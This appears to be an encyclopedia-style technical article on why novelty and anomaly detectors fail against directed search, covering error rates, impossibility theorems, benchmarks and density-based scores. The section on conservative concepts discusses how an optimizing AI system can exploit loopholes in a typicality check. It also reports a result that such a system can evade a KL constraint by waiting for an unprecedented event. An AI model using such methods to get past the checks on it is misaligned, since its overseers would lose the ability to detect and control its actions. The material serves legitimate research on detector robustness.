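# Limits of novelty and anomaly detection against directed optimization

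## Novelty scores and the opponents they face

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new input resembles a body of normal data. Banks use it on card payments, network operators on logins and traffic, and manufacturers on product images. Detectors usually learn from normal data alone, because examples of fraud or failure are scarce and the next case may not resemble any earlier one. The task is also called anomaly detection, outlier detection and, in work on neural networks, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

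Many anomalies, such as a worn bearing or a growing tumour, arise independently of any detector. The problem changes when a process selects inputs based on whether they pass the detector. A fraudster does this by adjusting payments until one goes through, and an optimization algorithm does it when it must satisfy a detector while pursuing another goal. Whether a novelty detector can withstand such a directed search is a question in statistics, computer security and, more recently, AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend.

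### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A normal (in-distribution) input is one that comes from the distribution that produced the detector's training data. "Anomaly" has two definitions. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, call a point anomalous when the normal distribution gives it a probability density below some small cut-off, so a rare breed of cat can be an anomaly among cats. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) detection literature, an anomaly is an input from some other distribution, such as a dog among the cats. Ruff and colleagues ignore the difference because much the same methods serve for both, which is probably fine for detecting a fault such as a worn bearing. The difference matters a good deal when an opponent chooses the input. An opponent's input that lands in a region crowded with normal inputs is not an anomaly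 under the density definition, but it is still one under the source definition, and a very hard one to catch. Error rates also need the source definition, because calculating the share of anomalies a detector catches requires a population of anomalies to count.

A detector computes a novelty score for each input. The score is higher when the input looks less like normal data (some papers reverse the sign), and the detector flags inputs that score above a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags, and the detection rate, or power, is the share of anomalies it flags.

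Take ten inputs whose scores happen to be the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The five normal ones score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the five anomalies score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. With the threshold at 5, the detector flags one normal input (the 8) and four anomalies, which makes a false-positive rate of 20% and a detection rate of 80%. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
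|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 8 | 0% | 40% |

Researchers use the AUROC to compare scores without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting one half, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The ten inputs form 25 pairs of one anomaly and one normal input. The anomaly scoring 4 outscores three normal inputs, those scoring 6 and 7 outscore four each, and those scoring 9 and 10 outscore all five. The anomaly scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%.

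A designer can set the threshold without any examples of anomalies by choosing the score that only, say, 5% of fresh normal inputs exceed. This fixes the false-positive rate, but the detection rate depends on which anomalies appear.

The best possible novelty score, in principle, is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the input under the anomaly distribution divided by its density under the normal one (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score reaches a higher detection rate at any given false-positive rate. A designer with only normal data cannot compute this ratio because the anomaly density is unknown. Ruff and colleagues point out that several standard methods assume, usually without saying so, that anomalies are spread evenly over the whole input space. The anomaly density is then a constant,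 so ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by how low their normal density is. Flagging low-density inputs is therefore the best possible test against evenly spread anomalies, but an opponent who chooses inputs deliberately does not spread them evenly.

### Four families of score

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) sorts the practical methods into four families. One family, density methods, fits a probability model to the normal data and gives high scores to inputs that are improbable under that model.

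Distance methods measure how far an input lies from the training data, often using a neural network's internal features instead of raw pixels. A common choice, the Mahalanobis distance, measures the gap to the nearest class average, scaled by how widely the features spread in each direction. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs with this distance. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats.

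Confidence methods reuse a classifier directly. A network that sorts images into classes gives each class a probability, and a low top probability marks the input as suspect. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as a simple first method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Its weakness is that a classifier can be very sure of a wrong answer. Across 14 image classifiers, Li and colleagues found that confidence-type scores, at thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, also accepted more than 60% of the anomalies on average. In other words, a 5% false-positive rate bought a detection rate below 40%. (Papers often report this figure as "FPR95", since they treat normal inputs as the class to find and count a missed anomaly as the false positive.)

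Reconstruction methods train a network to compress and rebuild its input, and use the rebuilding error as the score. The premise is that a network trained only on normal data will rebuild anything else badly, though Ruff and colleagues note that such networks rebuild some anomalies well.

Li and colleagues took their anomalies from ordinary image collections. Nobody had picked those images to fool the detector.

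### Who chooses the input

The mildest opponent is a distribution of anomalies that is fixed in advance but unknown to the designer. It may be hard to handle, but it does not react to the detector. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why the order of moves matters. Any procedure for making bad inputs that ignores the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution, and a defender who collects samples from it can train a new model on them. Once the procedure depends on the defender's model, there is no stable distribution to learn. The ten-input detector keeps its 80% against the fixed opponent.

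A bounded attacker may change a given input x to x + δ, where the size of δ, in some stated metric, is at most ε, the perturbation radius. For images, the metric is often the largest change to any single pixel value. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, call a detector robust if its verdict on every input stays correct for every such δ. An attack can either hide an anomaly or make a normal input look anomalous, and a defence against one need not help against the other. Two existing detectors, ODIN and PRO, slightly change each input before scoring it, ODIN to raise the classifier's confidence and PRO to lower it. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, found that such detectors resist one kind of attack but remain vulnerable to the other.

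Suppose that in the ten-input example the radius lets an attacker lower any anomaly's score by two points. The anomalies then score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. At the same threshold of 5, the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, and the AUROC, with three ties, falls from 84% to 66%.

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that real attackers limit themselves to small changes. In their example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate doesn't need an invisible change and can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. This is a fair objection to security claims, but the bounded case still matters. If small changes defeat a detector, an attacker with more freedom can defeat it too, and *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) describes even the bounded problem, which it calls a toy, as largely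 unsolved.

The strongest opponent is a search that can pick any input, rather than only inputs within some radius of a starting point. It may follow gradients, use evolution, or draw many candidates and keep the best. A normal input is enough to pass the filter, so the interesting case is a search for inputs that pass and also achieve something else, as malware must still run after slipping past the filter. Formally, the search maximizes an objective U(x) while keeping the score s(x) at or below the threshold.

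In the example, only the anomaly that scores 4 passes at threshold 5. If it serves the purpose of an opponent who can search freely, that opponent submits it every time and the detection rate is zero. The AUROC on the original test set is still 84%. AUROC is an average over pairs, so it gives almost no information about the single worst input, which is the only one this opponent uses.

### Conservative concepts

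The free search matters to alignment researchers because of a proposal to put a novelty check inside an AI system. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) imagine teaching a system to make screwdrivers by showing it 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The naive method trains a classifier on these examples and has the system produce whatever the classifier labels a screwdriver with the highest confidence. This can fail because the maximization turns up strange objects that are poorly represented among the negative examples. The system might settle on extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The designers want a conservative concept, which excludes highly atypical instances and edge cases.

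Such a concept must be neither too broad nor too narrow. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a page from an online encyclopedia with many entries on alignment, illustrates this with a concept that covers 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. "All odd numbers" fits but is too broad, because it admits 9 to the power 999, which is nothing like the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" admits nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" admits seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is too narrow, because a system that used it could never produce a new instance. The page also applies the idea to a burrito that must be safe to eat. A designer who relies on negative examples has to think of botulinum toxin, then ricin, then radioactive iodine. The hope is that a simple, narrow boundary around a few good burritos would exclude all the poisons without anyone listing them.

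Taylor and colleagues suggest that good anomaly detection could help here. The system's planner would look for the best plan among those that pass a typicality check, which puts optimization pressure on the detector even though nobody is hostile. They observe that an autoencoder, a common reconstruction model, may have weird inputs that it treats as a match for the training data. Arbital warns that strong optimization will seek out any loophole in what counts as conservative, though it allows that the notion might be simple enough to have none. It suggests treating an instance as exceptional if it is the only conservative one with the special property the optimizer wants, but then any planned event is exceptional simply because the system planned it. It also suggests referring unusual steps to a human, which depends on how well the human checks them. Neither source offers a working construction,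 and Taylor and colleagues leave open whether conservative concepts form a natural category.

A related method has worked on a small scale in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and a reward model, a second network that predicts quality, picks one. As N grows, the reward model's mistakes increasingly determine which answer wins. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract a novelty penalty from the reward. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and its prediction error on a new answer is the penalty. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy without the penalty peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks far from the penalty network's training data, accuracy fell from 17.3% to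 1.7% without the penalty and from 18.5% to 11.0% with it. Choosing by the novelty score alone did better still, at 22.1% for N = 512.

So a typicality check can still work under some search. But this search was weak, because every candidate was an ordinary sample from one language model and no step altered an answer to lower its penalty.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the worry about stronger optimizers. The optimizer it studies must keep its action probabilities close to those of a learned model of trusted people, as measured by KL divergence. The learned model is an ideal Bayesian predictor that assigns some probability to every computable hypothesis and more to those with short programs. One hypothesis is that the people will behave as usual until some event that has never happened before, and from then on will maximize the optimizer's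 reward. Past data cannot count against this hypothesis, so the predictor must leave it some probability, and an optimizer that waits for the event can then follow it with little divergence. The divergence depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. More training data helps extremely slowly, as simple events occur and stop being unprecedented. The theorem concerns an idealized predictor, and an experiment with a real language model produced bad but not catastrophic behaviour. The proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which again depends on recognizing unfamiliar situations.

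### What each kind of evidence can settle

Impossibility theorems cover every detector of a given type at once. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, for any single score there are anomaly distributions that produce exactly the same distribution of scores as normal data. Such a theorem does not establish whether those anomaly distributions occur, or how hard it would be for an opponent to find them. Learnability theorems, like those of Garov and Chaudhuri, concern when an algorithm can learn from samples to detect anomalies with close to the lowest possible error, and their usefulness depends on how realistic their assumptions about the anomalies are. A certificate is narrower and firmer. It is a proof, for one trained network and one input, that no perturbation within a given radius changes the verdict, and it guarantees nothing outside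 that radius.

One successful attack shows that a detector fails against that opponent, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. *Position* argues that many evaluations of defences still lack rigor, so a claim of robustness deserves little weight unless the testers used an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular detector. Search experiments such as the one by Yu and colleagues test only one search strength, and going from 512 samples to a far more capable optimizer is extrapolation. Detectors in use are tested by real opponents with limited time and money, limits that most theorems leave out. However, the operators of these detectors can count only the intrusions that somebody eventually noticed.

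## Why no test detects every anomaly

The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies when the distributions of normal inputs and anomalies are both fully specified. Let p be the density of normal inputs and q the density of anomalies. Choose a constant c so that the rule "flag x when q(x) is greater than c·p(x)" has a false-positive rate of exactly α. By the lemma, no rule with a false-positive rate of α or less has a higher detection rate, so the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is the best possible novelty score.

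The likelihood-ratio rule flags exactly the inputs where q − c·p is positive, so no other rule can have a larger total of q − c·p over the inputs it flags. For any rule, that total equals its detection rate minus c times its false-positive rate. Therefore, no rule can have a higher detection rate than the likelihood-ratio rule without also having a higher false-positive rate.

The best rule depends on q. Suppose that normal measurements follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the designer accepts a 5% false positive rate. If the anomalies follow the same curve centred on +2, the best rule flags everything above 1.64 and catches 64% of them. The same rule catches only about 0.01% of anomalies centred on −2. A compromise that flags everything above 1.96 or below −1.96 catches 52% of either kind. The drop from 64% to 52% is small because a single measurement can drift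 in only two directions.

### A proof by counting

Suppose that normal data are uniform on 1,000 points. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate flags 50 of them. Now take 1,000 possible sources of anomalies, one for each point, where each source always produces its own point. The detector catches only the 50 sources whose points it flags, so its average detection rate over all the sources is 50/1,000, or 5%. A detector that ignores the input and flags 5% of cases at random has the same average. The average is 5% whichever 50 points the designer picks.

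The same argument applies to anomaly distributions that cover more than one point. If a set of them, mixed in equal proportions, gives the distribution of normal data, then a detector's average detection rate over the set equals its false-positive rate, because samples from the mixture are distributed exactly like normal data.

However, normal data produce each of the 1,000 points equally often, so none of them is an anomaly under the density definition. A designer who knows which points normal data can occupy can flag any anomaly outside them without causing false positives. The counting argument therefore applies only where anomalies overlap with normal data. Overlap is hard to avoid in practice, partly because quite different distributions can share the same values of a single score. Designers who must learn the normal region from samples face a further obstacle, and Garov and Chaudhuri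 prove a separate no-free-lunch theorem for this case.

If a detector flags 50 of 1,000 possible points, an opponent who knows which ones can always evade it by submitting one of the other 950. Choosing the 50 points uniformly at random guarantees a 5% detection rate. No method can guarantee more, because the detection rate averages 5% across all points, so at least one point is detected no more than 5% of the time.

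### The assumption inside a density score

Detectors no longer perform equally when some points are more likely than others in normal data. Suppose 500 common points share 95% of the probability and 500 rare points share the remaining 5%. A detector that flags exactly the rare points has a false-positive rate of 5%. It catches the 500 single-point sources at rare points and misses the 500 at common points, so it detects half of all 1,000, ten times the random rate.

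Whether a detector is good depends on where anomalies come from. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) makes this dependence explicit. It defines an input x as anomalous when h(x), the density of the normal data relative to a reference distribution μ, is at or below a level ρ. The designer must supply μ, and this choice is as much a part of the definition of an anomaly as the choice of ρ. Gaussian mixtures, nearest-neighbour density estimates and other standard methods implicitly use a uniform μ, which corresponds to evenly spread anomalies.

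They also show that finding the region of high density is the same problem as telling normal data apart from samples of μ. With probability s = 1/(1 + ρ), draw a normal input and label it +1. Otherwise draw an input from μ and label it −1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x carries the label +1 is

s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s),

which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) is greater than (1 − s)/s, and that is ρ. The best classifier for this artificial problem is therefore the density threshold itself. Practitioners had long generated fake anomalies and trained an ordinary classifier on them, and this result justifies the trick provided they sample the fakes from a suitable μ.

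The likelihood ratio of μ against the normal data is 1/h, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the points with the lowest density h is the best test against anomalies drawn from μ. If μ is uniform on all 1,000 points, the best test flags the rare ones. If μ is uniform on the 500 common points, each of which has 0.19% of the normal probability, a 5% false-alarm rate allows the test to flag only 26 of them, so it detects 5.2% of the anomalies.

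### A limited budget of power

Goodness-of-fit tests assess whether a whole sample comes from a given distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the sample's cumulative distribution with the expected one. It can detect any fixed departure given a large enough sample, but no single sample size is enough for every departure.

Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, examined what such tests achieve at a given sample size. A departure from the normal distribution has a direction, meaning the shape of the distortion, and a size. Janssen measures size on a scale that shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, because departures on that scale are neither obvious nor hopeless. On this scale, a test built for one known direction catches a departure of size 2 with probability 64% at a 5% false-positive rate, whatever the sample size.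 But there are infinitely many directions at right angles to each other, such as a shift, a widening and ever finer ripples. For any test whatsoever, the powers against departures of size up to K in these directions satisfy

Σᵢ (powerᵢ − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

The proof represents the verdict as 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. On normal data, the verdict's variance is at most α(1 − α). The extra power against a departure equals the covariance between the verdict and that departure's likelihood ratio. Likelihood ratios for directions at right angles are independent, so each accounts for a separate share of the verdict's variance, and these shares add up to at most the total. The last factor in the formula is the variance of the likelihood ratio for a departure of size K.

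With α = 5% and K = 2, the right-hand side is about 2.55. A test can match the specialist's 64% power in at most seven directions. If it spreads its power equally over 100 directions, it reaches at most 21% in each. The maximum falls to 10% for 1,000 directions and 6.6% for 10,000, barely above the false-positive rate. Every test has nearly flat power outside some finite-dimensional set of directions.

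This limit is restrictive only for small departures. At K = 4 the right-hand side exceeds 400,000, so the inequality no longer rules out high power in a very large number of directions, though a particular test may have high power in far fewer. Janssen recommends that statisticians find out which directions their tests favour and choose those directions from practical experience. Roughly speaking, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is most sensitive to a change in the median.

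### Watching more attributes

A similar trade-off affects a detector that inspects many attributes of a single input. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, use the example of someone sorting stones in a mine, where one stone is the largest and another is the hardest. The more attributes count towards strangeness, the less any single attribute stands out.

Their model gives each normal input d independent attributes, each following the standard bell curve. An anomaly is the same except that one attribute has shifted by Δ. The detector flags inputs of low normal density, which here means inputs whose squared attributes have a large sum. For normal inputs this sum has mean d and variance 2d. For anomalies it has mean d + Δ² and variance 2d + 4Δ². When d is large both sums follow bell curves, and a threshold of d + y·√(2d) keeps the false-positive rate constant. The shift moves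 the anomalies' mean by Δ², but the spread grows as √(2d), so in units of the spread the shift is about Δ²/√(2d). The detection rate is then approximately

false-positive rate + (Δ²/√(2d)) · φ(y),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The advantage over random flagging shrinks as one over the square root of d. For Δ = 4 and a 5% false-positive rate, the model gives these values:

| Attributes watched | Detection rate |
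|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 6% |

The theorem covers detectors that flag low density, and a different detector can do better on these particular anomalies. With 100 attributes, a detector that uses only the most extreme attribute catches 72% of the anomalies. If a shift of the same total length is spread evenly, so that every attribute moves by 0.4, that detector catches 11%. The density detector still catches 29%, because its detection rate depends only on the length of the shift. An opponent who can choose the direction of the shift will choose the one the detector handles worst. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, considers the tests with the best worst-case power over d directions and finds that the departure they need grows as the fourth root of d. The same law holds in the model of Reiss and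 colleagues, where Δ² must grow as √d.

Real data show a similar pattern. Reiss and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour detector on healthy patients from the Pima diabetes dataset and tested whether it flagged diabetics. They added the eight attributes one at a time, the most relevant first. Performance rose up to the fourth attribute and fell with each one after that. On images of cars and faces, they compared a nearest-neighbour detector with a simple classifier that used the same network features but was also trained on labelled anomalies. The classifier did much better, so the features contained the relevant information, but the unsupervised detector did not separate it from the rest.

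Designers usually deal with this by deciding in advance which attributes matter. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) describes a surveillance system that measures only the type of object, its speed and the pose of people, and achieved the best results on three standard video datasets. This approach is sensible for an industrial process, since engineers know how their machines fail. It is riskier against an intruder, who gains a good deal from learning which attributes the system measures.

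### A weak assumption can be enough

In at least one setting, a designer needs to assume very little. *Optimal Spatial Anomaly Detection* (Wang and Zheng, 2025) studies a square grid of n noisy measurements, such as sea surface temperatures, in which some regions have a different average from the rest. The task is to locate those regions, and the error is the number of grid points that the method misclassifies. This error differs from the detection rate of a yes/no test, but the role of assumptions is easy to compare.

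The first assumption is that any vertical line through the grid crosses an anomalous region in at most a fixed number of segments. Regions may be crooked, have holes or come in several pieces. If the signal is strong enough and the regions are far enough apart, the method makes an error of order √n·log n, so the share of misplaced points goes to zero as the grid grows. No method can do better than order √n.

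Finding an anomalous region in a noisy grid is an ill-posed problem if the region can have any shape. For a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, the worst-case error of every method is proportional to n, the number of grid points, so a larger grid does not reduce the share of mistakes. This is probably because neighbouring points help only if the points in a region are clustered together. If a region can be any scatter of points, each point has to be judged on its own single noisy measurement. Marine heatwaves do form clusters, so oceanographers lose almost nothing by assuming this, but someone tampering with an image can choose scattered pixels.

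### What the benchmarks found

If detectors differ mainly in which anomalies they detect best, none should be best overall across many datasets. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 algorithms on 57 tabular datasets, in 98,436 experiments. None of the 14 unsupervised algorithms, which use no labels, was statistically better than the others.

In the same study, most partly supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one with labels for only 1% of the anomalies. Han and colleagues also made four kinds of artificial anomalies, including points scattered evenly across the range of the data and points whose features lacked their usual dependence on each other. For specific kinds, the best unsupervised method beat even methods with labels, because its built-in assumption matched that kind of anomaly.

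Later comparisons on these datasets give similar results. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) compares 17 methods on 47 of them. Its new method has the highest average AUROC, 77.7%, compared with 76.2% for isolation forest, a standard older method. The new method ranks first on 7.4 of the 47 datasets, with ties split between methods, and no other method ranks first on more. *FlexTab* (2026) again reports that unsupervised methods are statistically equivalent on ADBench, and that a plain nearest-neighbour method is as valid as any other.

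A statistical tie over 57 datasets may only mean that 57 are too few to reveal a difference. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) assembles 2,446 datasets and finds statistically significant differences between methods. It attributes the strong results of nearest-neighbour methods on ADBench to the benchmark's anomalies, which mostly resemble random noise added to all features at once. Distance to the nearest normal points detects such noise well. The best methods still perform similarly, however. In *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a pretrained network called OutFormer only matches the best existing methods over more than 1,500 datasets.

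The finding that all unsupervised methods are equally good was probably an artefact of a small benchmark, but the finding that no method is best in every case has held up better. All these benchmarks use anomalies collected or generated in advance, so they provide little evidence of how well a detector works against an opponent who reacts to it.

### Averages over worlds nobody lives in

Critics of David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems have asked since the 1990s why an even average over all possible anomalies should matter if real data favour some detectors over others. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. Three yes/no features (temperature, colour and smell) make eight kinds of bowl, and a learner has seen whether six of them are tasty. The other two can be tasty or not in four combinations.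 Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one combination, one right in two, and none right in the last. Averaged evenly over the four combinations, every learner's error on the unseen bowls is therefore one half.

The objection is that giving the four combinations equal weight already assumes that learning is impossible, because the next bowl remains a coin toss however many the learner has tasted. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add evidence that real data are not like this. Nearly all datasets drawn uniformly at random from the possible ones are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the data can reproduce them, but real datasets compress well. They also reshaped tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into pictures and gave them to networks designed for image recognition, which still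 provably did better than chance. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that there is a free lunch if simple problems get more weight than complicated ones.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he uses the even average as a tool for proving things about other distributions and never advocated it as a description of the world. How well an algorithm performs depends on how closely it is aligned with the distribution of problems it meets, and knowing that this distribution is uneven is not enough to work out which algorithm it favours. On this view, a preference for simple problems is another assumption that its defenders still have to argue for.

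Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. In their view, Wolpert has given no good reason for weighting all possible worlds evenly, and they doubt that a probability distribution over possible worlds means much. They accept a weaker claim that needs no average: every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. Many standard methods also take a model as input, and the user can justify them relative to that model. In anomaly detection, the reference distribution μ of Steinwart and colleagues serves as this model.

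The weaker claim is easy to check on the 1,000 points. If all the anomalies fall on a point that the detector does not flag, it misses every one. Another detector with the same false-positive rate catches them all by flagging that point instead of one of the first detector's 50. This hardly matters for worn bearings, which wear out in a few familiar ways that engineers can build a detector around. The objection to even averages seems right in such cases.

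This argument has much less force when an opponent chooses the input, because the opponent needs only one situation in which the detector fails, however rarely that situation would occur naturally. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the learning problems they discuss from adversarial test inputs. But an opponent usually wants more than to pass the detector. If only the 500 rare points in the earlier example were useful to a fraudster, the detector that flags them would stop every fraud with a 5% false positive rate. The outcome depends on how much the inputs that serve the opponent overlap with normal data, which has to be established separately for each application.

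## Density and typicality as novelty scores

In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed safeguarding neural networks by flagging low-density inputs and declining to make predictions for them. The idea became practical for images with deep generative models, networks that learn to produce new examples like their training data. Several kinds of these models can also compute a density, or likelihood, for any image.

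### Foreign images with higher likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which means the model gave a typical house number about 2^3300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

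A model trained on clothing images likewise gave new clothing images 2.958 bits and handwritten digits 1.833. Two other types of generative model failed in the same way. The effect occurs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers.

A low-density detector does much worse than chance on such pairs. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) repeated the test on clothing and digits with the PixelCNN++ model and got an AUROC of 9.7%.

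### A Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions

High density can be a poor sign of normality even when the detector has the exact density. Let a normal input be a list of 10,000 independent numbers, each from the standard bell curve. The density at x depends only on the length ‖x‖:

log p(x) = −‖x‖²/2 − 5,000·log(2π).

The squared length is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1 each. Samples therefore have a length of about 100, give or take 0.7, and fewer than one in a hundred billion is shorter than 95.

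The density of a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions is highest at the zero vector, where it is e^5000 times the density at length 100. Samples almost never land near zero because there is so little volume there. The volume at length r grows as r^9999 while the density falls as e^(−r²/2), and their product peaks just below 100. A low-density detector with a 5% false-positive rate flags only vectors longer than about 101.2. A search that maximizes the density ends at the zero vector, which the detector passes even though the normal source would never produce it.

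In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suspected that image models behave the same way. Their clothing model had given an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, but it never generated one. They proposed a typicality test, which flags an input if its negative log-density is far from the average for normal data in either direction. In the Gaussian case, the difference from the average is (‖x‖² − 10,000)/2, so the result depends only on the length of x. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test accepts vectors with lengths from 98.6 to 101.4 and rejects the zero vector.

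The typicality test also passes the vector of 10,000 ones. Its length is exactly 100, so no input can get a better score. A vector of one 100 followed by 9,999 zeros scores equally well, though its first entry is a hundred standard deviations from the mean. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss anomalies whose typical set lies inside that of the normal data, and they consider this a reasonable limitation. It probably is for anomalies that arise by accident, but a search can easily exploit it by rescaling any nonzero vector to length 100.

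Li and colleagues object that length is only one of many features that hardly vary in high dimensions. The average of the 10,000 coordinates is another, and in normal samples it stays within about 0.01 of zero. The zero vector is typical by this measure, while the all-ones vector is a hundred standard deviations from the mean. A detector that checks both features rejects both vectors but accepts a vector that alternates between 1 and −1. A score based on the shortest description of an input would catch all three vectors, but no algorithm can compute it exactly.

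### Density depends on the coordinates

A density is an amount of probability per unit of something, so it changes with the unit. Suppose that a machine cuts cubes with sides between 0 and 1 cm, and that the density of side x is 2x, which makes large cubes more common than small ones. An inspector could record the face area, x², or the volume, x³, without losing any information. If z is the new measurement, the change-of-variables formula is

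density of z = density of x ÷ |dz/dx|.

For the area, dz/dx is 2x and the new density is 1 everywhere. For the volume, dz/dx is 3x² and the new density is 2/(3x), which is highest for the smallest cubes.

| Side of cube | Density by side | Density by face area | Density by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm | 0.2 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 cm | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

An inspector who records the cubes' sides and flags the 5% with the lowest density will flag those with sides under 0.22 cm. An inspector who records volumes will flag those with sides over 0.97 cm, and one who records face areas will have no reason to flag any, because every area has the same density. The Gaussian's density ranking also depends on how the data are described. If the designer describes each vector by its length r and direction, the density gains a factor of r^9999 and peaks near length 100, so the zero vector becomes the least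 dense point.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that re-encoding data can produce almost any ranking of points by density. For any density p that is positive throughout a convex region, and any continuous score s that stays above some positive number, they construct a continuous, reversible re-encoding under which each point's density equals its score. It stretches only the last coordinate, at the rate p/s, and the change-of-variables formula divides p by this rate, leaving s. With two or more coordinates, a re-encoding can also swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they are computed from the density.

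One example is a picture made of near-black pixels, a few white ones and a very few in one shade of dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a person, but they occupy a range of colours a thousand times smaller than the near-black ones, which raises their density to the same level. Both density and typicality tests flag the dark grey pixels instead of the white ones.

Nobody designed pixel values so that low density would match what people find strange, though Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely design input features to mislead a detector. The ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the stretching factor cancels. It requires a second density, which is the reference distribution that Steinwart and colleagues ask the designer to supply.

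### Distributions that a score cannot separate

A whole distribution can evade a detector in the same way as the all-ones vector. Zhang and colleagues prove this for almost any score that reduces an input to a single number. The proof requires a set of score values that normal data reach with positive probability, where more than one normal input shares each value. Some other distribution then has exactly the same distribution of scores as normal data, so its detection rate equals the false-positive rate at every threshold and the AUROC is 50%.

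The proof constructs such a distribution by splitting the normal inputs that share a score into two parts, A and B, each with positive probability. Each anomaly's score is drawn from the distribution of scores in normal data. An input with that score is then chosen, but inputs from A are chosen less often than they occur in normal data. The anomalies therefore follow a different distribution from normal inputs, but their scores follow the same one.

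In the Gaussian example, inputs with the same density form a sphere around zero. We can replace each normal vector with the vector of the same length whose 10,000 coordinates are all equal and positive. The new vectors look nothing like normal data, but their lengths have the same distribution, so neither the density nor the typicality test can detect them. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the proposition with the two-dimensional version of this replacement.

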